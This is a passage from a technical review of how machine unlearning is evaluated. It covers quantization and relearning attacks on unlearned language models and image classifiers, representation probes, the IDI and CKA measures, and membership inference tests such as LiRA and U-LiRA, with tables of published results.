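Companies often store a model's weights less precisely to save memory, a step known as quantization. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this routine step can reverse unlearning without any training at all. In its simplest form, it replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of a step size Δ:

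Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ), where Δ = (largest absolute weight) ÷ 2^(N−1)

and N is the number of bits. If the largest weight is 200, the step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. Now suppose unlearning moves a weight from 5 to 7. At 4 bits, both values round to zero, and the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to different values, so the change survives. Unlearning methods usually make small changes in order to protect the model's other abilities, and 4-bit rounding can erase many of these changes.

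The next table gives MUSE's scores for how closely models reproduce the Harry Potter books, where 100 is a perfect copy. Two of the methods penalize the model for drifting from the original model on the retain set.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent with drift penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with drift penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
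| Gradient ascent with ordinary retain training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Retrained | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

The retrained model is a good control. Rounding its weights hardly changed its score, so quantization doesn't by itself make a model recite Harry Potter. But quantization made two apparently successful unlearned models reproduce the books almost as well as the quantized original. The third unlearned model scored 17.9, only slightly more than the retrained one, which is weak evidence against that method. Gradient ascent used on its own passed only because it had wrecked the model.

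These results are directly relevant to the mutual-information criterion that Deeb and Roger proposed. A fixed rounding rule can destroy information about the books but cannot add any, so if the rounded weights contain the text, the unrounded weights must contain it too.

Zhang and colleagues report that, on average, retained knowledge rose from 21% at full precision to 83% at 4 bits for methods with some form of retain loss. This average is harder to interpret than the scores for reproducing text, because an unlearned model with no hidden knowledge could still reach a large share of the original's score on MUSE's questions about the books. The quantized retrained model, which was not trained on the books, scored 24.1 on these questions, compared with 36.8 for the quantized original.

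A method can also pass the quantization test by moving the weights further. Zhang and colleagues did this with a higher learning rate on selected parts of the model, and several of their models then barely changed when rounded to 4 bits. Rounding no longer undoes the unlearning in those models, but they could still contain what they learned from the books.

### Bringing back a class of images

Image classifiers make it practical to retrain a control for every test. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, worked with classifiers that had supposedly forgotten one class, and tried to restore it without using any images:

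1. They generate random vectors at the point where the network's features enter its final layer, and let that layer assign each one to a class.
2. For each remembered class, they keep the vectors that the layer classifies most confidently, with their labels.
3. They take the vectors it classifies least confidently and relabel them as the forgotten class.
4. They retrain only the final layer on both groups and test the result on real images.

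They also ran an earlier attack that uses five real images of the forgotten class. The table shows average accuracy on that class after each attack. Before the attacks, the models unlearned with Bad Teacher, DELETE and SCRUB all scored under 4%. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small images, and TinyImageNet has 200.

| Model | CIFAR-10, no images | CIFAR-10, five images | TinyImageNet, no images | TinyImageNet, five images |
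|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Teacher | 96.2% | 70.9% | 44.2% | 86.2% |
| DELETE | 95.2% | 75.9% | 33.8% | 48.4% |
| SCRUB | 33.2% | 1.4% | 35.8% | 59.2% |
| Retrained | 32.7% | 10.5% | 39.4% | 4.2% |

The retrained model had never seen the forgotten class, yet the attack without images raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 32.7%. The features the model had learned for the other nine classes were evidently good enough to identify many examples of the tenth. SCRUB's 33.2% is therefore no evidence of hidden knowledge, but the results for Bad Teacher and DELETE are very hard to explain without hidden knowledge.

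Dehghani and colleagues turn this comparison into a score. They calculate recovery R_f, the rise in accuracy on the forgotten class, and preservation R_r, which is 1 minus any loss of accuracy on the other classes. The relearning score is their harmonic mean:

RS = 2 × R_f × R_r ÷ (R_f + R_r)

The excess is a method's score minus the retrained model's score for the same class. Using the CIFAR-10 averages, DELETE scores about 0.96 and the retrained model 0.49, so the excess is about 0.47. The preservation term stops an attack from succeeding by labelling everything as the forgotten class.

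An unlearning method can appear to forget as well as retraining does under one attack and fail another, so matching a retrained model on a single attack doesn't prove forgetting. On TinyImageNet, eight of the ten methods recovered less than the retrained model in the attack without images, so they seemed to have forgotten the class. But with five real images, all ten recovered far more than the retrained model's 4.2%, and SCRUB reached 59.2%.

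### When little comes back

As with RMU on Llama, damage can make a model look as if it has forgotten. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes relearning attacks on 11 versions of a Llama model unlearned on WMDP. The attacks raised the accuracy of the RMU version by 27 percentage points and that of an RMU variant by 30. Some other versions recovered little, but their general behaviour had already collapsed.

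A model that scores 50% after unlearning has less room to improve under a relearning attack than one that scores 25%, even if both still contain the same facts. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore takes models with nearly equal accuracy before the attack and compares their final accuracy on held-out questions. Some methods built to resist relearning do well on such tests. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), for instance, 1,000 steps of retraining on two topics recovered only 9 of 60 answers on three others.

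Even the comparison with a retrained model can give different results on different datasets. *UNO* (2025) reports relearning attacks on image generators in which every unlearned model produced more forgotten images than the retrained model on a dataset of faces, but fewer on handwritten digits. Producing fewer is not necessarily better, because if the goal is to remove the data's influence, an unlearned model should relearn at about the same speed as the retrained one.

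Setting a fixed limit on acceptable recovery or damage takes less compute than retraining a model as a control, but even a correctly retrained model can fail such a limit. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught small language models invented facts and built a retrained model for each of 45 combinations of model and random seed. In one check, they taught the forgotten facts again and measured how far the model ended up from the original on other text. With a fixed limit, the correctly retrained model passed this check in only 7 of the 45 cases and passed the whole set of checks in only one.

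Yang and Yeung also found that repeated retraining on the same data gave noticeably different results for individual facts. One retrained model is therefore only one example of what true forgetting could look like, and a small excess over it may be due to chance. The gaps for Bad Teacher on CIFAR-10 and the quantized Harry Potter models are far too large for this variation to explain, but many published differences are much smaller.

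### Can the test supply the answers?

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that a recovery test may add new information to the model, which evaluators then mistake for knowledge it had retained. Several of them had helped to create TOFU, and their first example uses that benchmark. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of its 200 invented authors and trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU, so it couldn't have known anything about these authors. Its accuracy on held-out questions about other authors still improved significantly.

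This is a serious problem for relearning tests that use those questions. Some of the gain may come from practice with multiple-choice questions, or from patterns that the right options share and the wrong ones lack. In either case, a model that has truly forgotten the authors would seem to remember some of them after retraining. The experiment in effect serves as a never-trained control, showing how much apparent recovery a researcher would have to subtract.

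Their second argument concerns attacks that search for a string of text, or prefix, to place before every question. In an earlier study, a 100-token prefix had raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues compare the information in the prefix with the information in the answers:

- **Prefix:** 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry 100 × log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits.
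- **Answers:** each of about 1,300 questions has four options, or two bits, and 55% of them come to about 1,430 bits.

The prefix could therefore hold all the answers that the attack recovered. Feng and colleagues could have made an even stronger claim about capacity, because their estimate ignores guessing. By the standard formula from information theory, reaching 55% accuracy rather than 25% requires at least 0.29 bits per question, or only about 380 bits in total.

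The prefix had room for all the answers, but that doesn't show it contained them. The attackers had fitted it to fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits, and the search never processed the other questions. The search also pushed the unlearned model's activations towards those of the original model, which could answer the questions. This gave it another source of information, but it compared the two models only on the few questions used for fitting. It is very hard to see how that could have put hundreds of unrelated answers into the prefix. More likely, the prefix disrupted whatever was suppressing the answers.

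Feng and colleagues also tried to show injection directly. They trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted to the questions, then used seven of those questions to search for a prefix that worked well on the overfitted model. Adding this prefix to the questions raised the ordinary base model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

That is a gain of roughly 180 correct answers from a prefix fitted to seven. The overfitted model had seen the whole test, so some information could in principle have passed from it into the prefix. But the base model may have known more biology than its 39.9% suggested, and the prefix may simply have helped it answer multiple-choice questions. Researchers could separate these explanations by fitting a prefix in the same way to a model that had memorised wrong answers. If that prefix improved the base model just as much, it would be drawing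 out knowledge the model already had. Without this control, the higher score doesn't show that the prefix injected facts.

Some very small relearning attacks also count against the objection. Feng and colleagues cite one in which retraining an RMU model on just five examples from the retain set raised its accuracy on the biology questions from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five examples are too few to teach a model hundreds of unrelated facts, though they can restore a habit of answering.

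### Answers that depend on the format

Recovery can also depend on how researchers score an answer. The prefix attack reached 53.9% on WMDP's biology questions when Feng and colleagues scored the letter that the model chose, but only 26.3% when they scored the text of the answer. Relearning attacks showed a similar gap, especially on models unlearned with NPO. Hu, Fu and colleagues found that retraining a model unlearned with RMU easily restored its multiple-choice answers, but they couldn't get it to complete sentences from the forgotten material.

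A model that chooses the right letter over half the time on four-option questions must be getting information from somewhere. Its low text scores don't change that, because recognising an answer is easier than producing it. The low text scores do matter for risk, because someone who wants instructions from a model needs it to write them, and may gain little from one that can only pick the right option from a list.

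Feng and colleagues propose two principles for future tests. The first is minimal information injection, which means that a test should add as little new information to the model as possible. They suggest that researchers set and disclose an "injection budget" for each attack. The second is downstream task awareness, which means that tests should cover the ways people will use the model, including open-ended questions as well as multiple choice.

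One existing measure, the adversarial compression ratio, limits the information that a prompt can supply. It is the length of a text divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. If a 10-token prompt produces a 40-token passage, the ratio is 4, and it is hard to argue that the prompt contained the whole passage. Feng and colleagues recommend such measures as a strict check. A high ratio strongly suggests that the text is still in the model, but a low ratio is inconclusive.

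### What independent facts and controls can settle

Deeb and Roger's design answers most of the objection that retraining injects the answers. If the facts in T give no information about those in V, training on T can't teach the model the answers to V. The random birthdays come closest to meeting this condition, and a model that had never learned them reached only 31.2%. RMU's high recovery rate on the same birthdays is therefore very good evidence that RMU left them in the weights, as is the 83% recovery in the model whose first layers Deeb and Roger had frozen.

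The other strong results avoid the objection in different ways. Simple rounding uses no data, and it didn't produce the missing text when applied to the retrained model. Retraining on other authors' names doesn't give the model the forgotten names. A model might guess "Al-Kuwaiti" for someone born in Kuwait City, but Yoon, Hong and colleagues counted a success only if it produced the full name.

The 88% recovery for facts learned in pretraining is less certain. Deeb and Roger had no model that had never learned those facts, because they would have had to pretrain one from scratch. Instead, they reduced the overlap between questions by keeping only 785 of WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. This should stop one question from teaching the answer to another, but it wouldn't remove clues in how the correct options were worded. Such clues are less likely in the questions about historical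 dates, because all four options are years.

Real facts are also rarely independent of the other facts a model has learned. For example, Juan Carlos became king when Franco died in 1975. A model that had lost the date he became king but retained the date of Franco's death could work out the answer, and retraining might make it more likely to do so. Knowledge removal would then have failed, but influence removal might not have, since a model trained without the removed data could make the same inference.

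## What do the model's internal representations show?

Researchers can also examine what the model computes on the way to an answer, without first changing the model as a relearning test does. Each layer's representation of the input is the list of numbers it passes to the next layer. In an image classifier, the last layer (the head) turns the final representation into a score for each class.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict something from a representation. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives the form of the usual kind, a linear probe:

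scores = Wh + b

Here h is the representation, and training the probe changes only W and b, so the network stays fixed. If a linear probe can identify images of a supposedly forgotten class, the representation must still separate those images from the rest, even though the model's own head no longer predicts that class.

### Forgetting with the last layer alone

Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, built a method that leaves every internal feature of the forgotten class in place. They call it head distillation, and it works on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier:

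1. They copy the original model and freeze every layer except the head.
2. They run the training images through the original model and set the forgotten class's score to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. If the original gave 80% to "airplane", 15% to "bird" and 5% to "ship", forgetting airplanes turns this into 0%, 75% and 25%.
3. They train the head of the copy to reproduce these altered probabilities.

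Head distillation took 6.2 seconds, while retraining from scratch took over two and a half hours. Jeon and colleagues compared it with five published unlearning methods. All six models had zero accuracy on the forgotten class. Head distillation came closest to the retrained model on a membership inference test and second closest in the similarity of its outputs. It also kept most of its accuracy on the other classes. An evaluator who saw only these scores would have ranked it among the best methods.

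To see what the published methods had failed to remove, Jeon and colleagues gave each model a new head with random weights and trained only the head on 2% of the data, about 1,000 images, with the other layers frozen. The retrained model reached at most 41% on the forgotten class, while the models unlearned with random labelling, SalUn and Bad Teacher all passed 82%. Random labelling trains the model on forget images with random labels, and SalUn does the same but updates only the weights that matter most for those images. Every head was trained on the same images, so the difference of at least 41 points must come from the frozen layers.

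Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, applied existing methods to the head alone and got much the same output scores as when they applied them to the whole network. For example, gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set reduced accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class to zero in both cases, and accuracy on the other classes was 93.1% with the head alone and 92.9% with the full network. They also prove, under idealised assumptions, that this method makes the head's weights for the forgotten class point directly away from the class's average features, so the features themselves need not change.

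### The Information Difference Index

Jeon and colleagues propose a score for what remains below the head. Let Y be 1 if an image belongs to the forgotten class and 0 otherwise, and let I be the mutual information between Y and a layer's representation. The Information Difference Index (IDI) is

IDI = Σ (I_unlearned − I_retrained) ÷ Σ (I_original − I_retrained)

where both sums run over the layers. A score of 1 means that the unlearned model's layers hold as much information about the forgotten class as the original's, and 0 means that they hold as much as the retrained model's. A negative score means they hold less.

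Suppose the last two blocks of layers each hold 0.30 bits in the original model, 0.28 and 0.12 in the retrained model, and 0.29 and 0.22 in the unlearned model. The unlearned model holds 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11 bits more than the retrained model, and the original holds 0.02 + 0.18 = 0.20 bits more, so the IDI is 0.11 / 0.20 = 0.55. The method has removed a little less than half of what retraining would remove.

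Nobody can calculate I exactly for a large network. Jeon and colleagues estimate it by freezing the network up to the chosen layer, resetting the layers above it and training them to separate forgotten images from the others. The estimate therefore reflects the information that the retrained layers can extract, which may be less than the chosen layer contains.

The table gives some of their scores for one forgotten class in CIFAR-10 and five in ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. EU-5 and EU-10 reset the last 5 and 10 layers, respectively, and retrain only those layers on the retain set.

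| Method | IDI, CIFAR-10 | IDI, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Bad Teacher | 1.014 | 1.152 |
| SalUn | 0.936 | 0.343 |
| Random labelling | 0.830 | 1.002 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.671 | 0.102 |
| EU-5 | 0.528 | 0.183 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.334 | 0.328 |
| COLA | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| SCRUB | −0.056 | 0.517 |
| EU-10 | −0.349 | −0.051 |

Some of these methods look fine when judged only by their outputs. Random labelling kept 95.7% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as the retrained model, but its IDI was 0.830. The ranking of methods also changes considerably between the two datasets. SCRUB, which trains the model to agree with the original on retain data and disagree on forget data, looks about as good as retraining on CIFAR-10, but its forgetting looks only half complete on ImageNet.

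COLA ("collapse and align") is Jeon and colleagues' own method. It pulls the images of each retained class into a tight cluster, which forces the forgotten images into those clusters too. It then attaches a new head and trains the whole network on the retain set. Because Jeon and colleagues proposed both IDI and the method that scores best on it, the result deserves some suspicion. However, they chose every method's settings by accuracy, not IDI, and COLA also scored about as low as the retrained model in the fresh-head test.

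An IDI of zero doesn't prove that a model is indistinguishable from a retrained one, although Jeon and colleagues say it does. The index adds up differences across blocks, so an excess of 0.06 bits in one block would cancel a shortfall of 0.06 bits in the other. Damage to the model also lowers the index. A network with random weights scored −1.281 on CIFAR-10, and EU-10's low ImageNet score came with a fall in test accuracy to 65.8%, compared with 75.9% for the retrained model.

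### What a network knows about a class it never saw

Probe results should be compared with those from the retrained model, because features learned from other classes can partly identify one that the network has never seen, as Dehghani and colleagues' relearning tests showed. For example, features such as legs and fur, learned from deer and dogs, would help tell horses from ships. Gao and colleagues measured this by training linear probes on all the classes, including the forgotten ones. The table shows the probes' accuracy on forgotten classes.

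| Model | CIFAR-10, one class | CIFAR-100, one class | CIFAR-100, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% | 75.9% |
| Retrained | 77.4% | 85.2% | 60.9% |
| Random labelling | 92.5% | 79.0% | 72.1% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 77.8% | 72.7% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% | 66.9% |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 67.1% | 67.2% | 62.3% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that current methods often fail to remove information from the hidden layers. Their first column supports this for random labelling and SalUn, but not for the last two methods, which score below the retrained model. In the second column, every unlearned model they tested scores below the retrained model. A probe accuracy of 79% is little evidence that a model has retained information about the class, because a model with no exposure to the class gets 85%.

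They know about this problem and respond by aiming lower than the retrained model. This changes the goal from removing the data's influence to something closer to removing knowledge, and it requires a network to represent horses less well than it could from what it knows about deer.

A fixed limit on probe accuracy wouldn't work either. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, probed a retrained CIFAR-10 model of the same design and got 45.1%, while Gao and colleagues got 77.4%. The teams probably trained their networks and probes differently, so probe accuracies mean little unless they are compared under identical conditions.

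### Ten retrained models as a reference

Since the results of retraining vary by chance, Yong and colleagues trained ten models without the forgotten class. They compared representations with centred kernel alignment (CKA). For a set of images, let X hold one model's representations, one image per row, and Y another's. The matrix XXᵀ then records how alike the first model finds each pair of images, and

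CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ ÷ (‖XXᵀ‖ × ‖YYᵀ‖)

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the two models agree about which images resemble each other. The next table shows results for one forgotten CIFAR-10 class. All the unlearned models in it had almost no accuracy left on that class and at least 96.9% on the others.

| Model | Mean CKA with retrained models, forgotten images | Linear probe, forgotten class |
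|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.580 | 98.2% |
| Another retrained model | 0.800 | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 0.517 | 46.0% |
| SSD | 0.603 | 70.2% |
| Amnesiac | 0.087 | 74.7% |
| POUR-P | 0.627 | 83.4% |
| POUR-D | 0.630 | 70.2% |

Retrained models scored between 0.777 and 0.836 when compared with one another, so chance variation in training can't explain the unlearned models' scores. Yong and colleagues ran six comparisons of this kind on seven methods. Every method fell outside the retrained models' range on all six, except POUR-P, which was inconclusive on two. An extra retrained model, kept back as a check, fell inside the range on five and was inconclusive on the sixth.

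A low CKA is good evidence against influence removal, but it doesn't mean that the model remembers the class. SCRUB's representations resemble the retrained models' even less than the original's do, yet a probe recovers no more about the class from SCRUB than from a retrained model. Amnesiac's representations differ from the retrained models' in nearly every respect, and a probe still identifies the class three times out of four. CKA is sensitive to any departure from retraining, including damage to the model, while the probe tests only whether the class can still be identified from the representations.

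Kim and colleagues found a similar mismatch on a larger scale. After they removed 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, every unlearned model was more similar to the original model than to the retrained one, as measured by CKA. Some of this bias is expected, because unlearning starts from the original's weights and retraining starts from scratch. Yong and colleagues' range for independently retrained models is a fairer guide to how large a gap should count.

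### Forgetting can require learning

IDI and probes test for what a method has left behind, but retraining can also produce features that the original model never had. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) prove this with a small artificial example in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*. One clue predicts the label throughout the data. A second clue predicts it in most of the data but points the wrong way in a small group, strongly enough for the two effects to cancel. A network trained on all the data relies on the first clue and never learns the second. When the network is retrained without the small group, the second clue becomes useful, and the network depends on it almost entirely. This can happen even if the group is arbitrarily small. A method that only erases features could never reproduce the retrained network in this example.

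The difference can matter even if the two models' outputs are identical. Write φ(x) for the representation of input x, and let someone train just the head for one step of size η on an example xᵢ. The output for x then changes by

−η × [φ(x) · φ(xᵢ)] × g

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. Both models have the same g, because their outputs agree. But if they disagree about how alike x and xᵢ are, the bracket differs and their outputs part after a single step.

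Dolgova and colleagues then used eight methods to remove 20 of CIFAR-100's classes from a small image model, and none closely reproduced the retrained model's features. To test the effect of this mismatch, they froze each model and trained a new head to recognise species of flowers. Accuracy was 90.3% for the retrained model and 89.7% for the original, but 75.5% for random labelling and 85.6% for a method designed to alter representations. Adding the retrained model's missing features to the SalUn model restored most of its lost accuracy, while adding random features did not, which suggests that the missing features are a cause of the loss. Poor accuracy on flowers doesn't show that a model retains information about the forgotten classes, though, so this is again a failure to match retraining and not a leak.

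### Putting the original's features back

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, wanted a test that needs no retrained model. They worked with a vision transformer that other researchers had pretrained on a very large image collection, fine-tuned it on ten classes and made it forget one, such as birds. Their test uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a representation as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, which tend to correspond to recognisable features:

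1. They find the features most specific to the forgotten class, 20 of them for CIFAR-10. Switching these off in the original model cost at least 95 points of accuracy on birds and hardly affected other classes.
2. They run an image through both the original and the unlearned model and read off these features at one layer.
3. They set each feature in the unlearned model to h_unlearned + 10 × (h_original − h_unlearned).
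4. They pass the result through the unlearned model's remaining layers and check whether it now recognises the class.

Jang and colleagues tested 12 methods, counting retraining as one. Random labelling went from 0% to 100% on birds at all three layers they tried, SCRUB from 6% to 100%, and SalUn from 0% to up to 96.3%. The researchers conclude that most methods only suppress the class.

But the retrained model, which started from the pretrained network and never used the bird images in the fine-tuning data, went from 0% to 99.6%. Jang and colleagues reasonably suggest that it inherited its bird features from pretraining. The test is therefore nearly useless here for judging whether a method removed the influence of those images, because a model never trained on them fails almost as badly as the worst method.

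The procedure also adds much of the bird signal it is meant to detect, and that signal comes from the original model. If a feature is 2 in the original and 0 in the unlearned model, the formula sets it to 20, ten times its original strength. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, found that fine-tuned language models often return to their earlier behaviour when they receive an earlier version's activations at a middle layer. So a successful restoration shows that the later layers can still use bird features, but not whether the unlearned model can still produce them.

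A low score is no more reliable. EU-K performed best, staying at 0% throughout, and Jang and colleagues credit it with effective deletion. EU-K resets the last K layers and freezes the earlier ones. At a frozen layer, the original and unlearned models have identical features, so the difference in the formula is zero and the test changes nothing, even though the layer still holds all the information it held in the original model. Whether this explains the result depends on K. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, resetting 5 layers left an IDI of 0.528, and it took 10 to bring the IDI below zero.

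### What probes miss in language models

Early probing studies of language models mostly found that knowledge survived unlearning. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) examined the model trained to forget Harry Potter and found that probes could recover the right answers to easy questions about the books about as well as from the original model. *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) reports the same pattern for skills that models were trained to forget using random labels.

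A probe that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than one that finds the supposedly forgotten facts. A representation is what the weights compute for one particular input, and the weights can hold facts that don't appear there in a simple form. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) reports that when the training data states each fact in only one way, a model can memorise the text without encoding the facts linearly in its representation of a person's name. A linear probe on the name would miss those facts.

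A probe can miss knowledge that RMU leaves in a model's weights, because RMU scrambles the activations the probe reads on forget-set text. When Deeb and Roger retrained RMU models on unrelated facts, most of the hidden facts came back, so they had still been in the weights.

A more capable probe might find knowledge that a linear one misses. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) replaces the linear multiple-choice probe that RMU's creators used with a decoder that writes free text from each layer, and tests the decoder on forget-set data held out from the decoder's training. But a capable decoder can learn to guess well by itself, so like any other probe, it needs to be checked on a retrained model.

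### Methods built to pass internal tests

Internal measures can become targets, just as output scores can. Gao and colleagues propose fixing the head's weights for each class to that class's average features, so that an unlearning method can no longer succeed by changing the head alone. Combined with the UNSIR method, this cut probe accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class to 31.2%, far below the retrained model's 77.4%, which is an overshoot by the standard of influence removal. Combined with random labelling, it left a model that had barely forgotten the CIFAR-10 class and still recognised 80.7% of it without any probe.

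POUR-P, which was designed to unlearn representations, is a clearer warning. In Yong and colleagues' comparison, it came closer to the retrained models by CKA than most of its rivals did. But it alters only the representation just before the head, the layer their main tests examine. The features one layer earlier are exactly those of the original model.

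## Do membership inference tests show that a record's influence is gone?

A model can learn the same class or fact from many training examples, so a probe that finds the class or fact doesn't show which examples taught it. Someone who asks a company to delete their data cares more narrowly about whether those records still affect the model. Membership inference addresses this directly by testing statistically whether a given record was in the model's training data. It also works for records that contain no fact to ask about, such as one face among thousands used to train an age classifier.

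Membership can be sensitive in itself. If a hospital trains a model only on records from patients with a certain disease, anyone who can tell that a person's record was in the training data learns that person's diagnosis.

Researchers test whether they can distinguish records the model has unlearned from records it never saw. If the unlearned records' influence is gone, no test should do better than chance. The two groups must be otherwise alike, or a test could succeed by detecting some other difference.

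### One threshold for every record

The simplest attack uses the model's loss, which training lowers on the training examples. The attacker chooses one threshold and classifies every record with a loss below it as a member of the training data. Researchers often report the attack's accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing would score 50%.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, show how misleading this figure can be. They trained an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, and the simple attack reached 60% accuracy. But among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which should have been the clearest members, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest losses, it was always right that the images were non-members. The attack could therefore reliably identify some non-members but no members.

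A single loss threshold can't account for some images being easier than others. A clear photo of a ship gets a low loss whether or not the model was trained on it, while a strange photo may get a high loss unless the model has memorised it.

Average accuracy also doesn't show which users are at risk. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks with the same average accuracy. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about every user. Only the first is a serious threat to anyone, because it is certain about a few users.

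"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" recommends reporting an attack's true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack correctly flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly flags. Researchers might make the attack strict enough to flag only 1% of non-members, then report the share of members it still catches. Flagging records at random would catch 1% of members. MUSE's privacy score instead uses the AUC, which averages the true-positive rate over all false-positive rates and can therefore miss a few badly exposed records.

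### A separate test for each record

Carlini and colleagues' stronger attack, LiRA (likelihood ratio attack), judges each record by its own standard:

1. The attacker trains many reference models, some with the record in their training data and some without it.
2. For each model, the attacker takes the probability p of the correct answer and converts it to x = ln(p/(1 − p)), which tends to give a more bell-shaped distribution.
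3. The attacker fits a normal distribution to the values of x in each group.
4. The attacker calculates x for the model under attack and compares how likely that value is under the two distributions.

LiRA caught about ten times as many members as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, adapted it to unlearning and called the result U-LiRA. One group of reference models now trains on the record and then unlearns it, and the other never has it. The test uses the ratio

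Λ = (density of x among models that unlearned the record) ÷ (density of x among models that never had it)

Suppose that models that never trained on the record typically give the correct answer a probability of 50%, so x is centred on 0. Models that unlearned the record typically give 88%, so x is centred on 2. If both distributions have a standard deviation of 1 and the model under attack also gives 88%, the ratio is e², or about 7, which means this output is about seven times as likely from a model that unlearned the record as from one that never trained on it.

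### From error rates to epsilon

These error rates can be connected to the formal definition of influence removal, which limits how much more often any test can flag an unlearned model than a retrained one. If a test has a true-positive rate TPR and a false-positive rate FPR, rearranging the definition gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) ÷ FPR)

An attack that identifies a few records with very few false positives can be much stronger evidence of remaining influence than one that is more accurate on average. With δ close to zero, an attack that catches 20% of unlearned records while wrongly flagging 1% of the others shows that ε is at least ln 20, or about 3. An attack that catches 60% and wrongly flags 40% is right more often on average, but it shows only that ε is at least ln 1.5, or about 0.4.

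The bound works in only one direction, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed.

### What the stronger test found

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10. They ran each unlearning method on every classifier with 40 different forget sets, each containing 200 images from one class, which produced 10,240 unlearned models per method. They used half of these as reference models and attacked the rest.

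Before unlearning, U-LiRA and the best of the weaker attacks tested were both more than 78% accurate. After unlearning with SCRUB or a method that encourages sparse weights, U-LiRA's margin over guessing was two to three times that of the weaker attack, whose accuracy fell below 55%. Judged by the weaker attack alone, unlearning would have looked nearly complete. The weaker attack did worse despite the advantage of being able to train on labelled outputs from the model it was attacking.

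However, the two attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so a membership test that takes little compute may be good enough to choose between methods, even if it underestimates how much influence remains.

Hayes and colleagues also tested PaLM 2, a Google language model. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 invented ones: 100 random strings, 100 items of private information (such as a fictional person's salary), and 100 false answers. After they unlearned one of these groups with either of two simple methods, U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at about 80% or higher for the private information and the false answers.

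The random strings behaved differently. One method made them almost indistinguishable from unseen strings after two passes, but further unlearning made their losses unusually large, which exposed them again. Falling accuracy on the forget set would have looked like steady progress throughout. Different records reach the right point at different times, so there may be no stopping point that suits them all.

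Hayes and colleagues tried to solve this by stopping the unlearning of each random string once its loss reached the average for models not trained on it. U-LiRA's accuracy was still above 75%. The losses of many strings kept rising after they were dropped, probably because the model was learning to assign low probability to any random string.

This attempt to optimise against the test failed, but U-LiRA has a weakness that a method could exploit. It assumes that the reference models' outputs follow a normal distribution. In a toy example where one group's outputs formed two peaks, U-LiRA's accuracy was about 58%, while a version without that assumption reached nearly 80%. Hayes and colleagues note that someone could easily give a model's outputs this shape without retraining it. A low U-LiRA score could then result from the shape of the outputs rather than from forgetting.

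### Records that the model has memorised

Models memorise some records, often mislabelled or ambiguous ones, much more strongly than others. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, argue that testing random records therefore understates the privacy risk. Using LiRA, they identified 627 of 25,000 CIFAR-10 images (2.5%) as highly memorised. On CIFAR-100, the share was about 10%.

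The RULI test makes two comparisons. The privacy comparison tests whether an attacker who has only the unlearned model can tell unlearned records from records never used in training. The efficacy comparison tests whether the unlearned model's outputs on a record match those of a model trained without it. RULI fits a flexible curve to the outputs, so it doesn't need U-LiRA's assumption that they are normally distributed.

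The table gives the true-positive rates of the privacy attack on CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 1%. In the last two columns, the forget set contained both highly memorised and less memorised images.

| Method | Random images | Less memorised images | Highly memorised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse fine-tuning | 1% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| SCRUB | 3% | 0.0% | 8.5% |
| Gradient ascent, then retain training | 7% | 0.0% | 22.8% |
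| Gradient ascent and retain training together | 4% | 1.6% | 18.5% |

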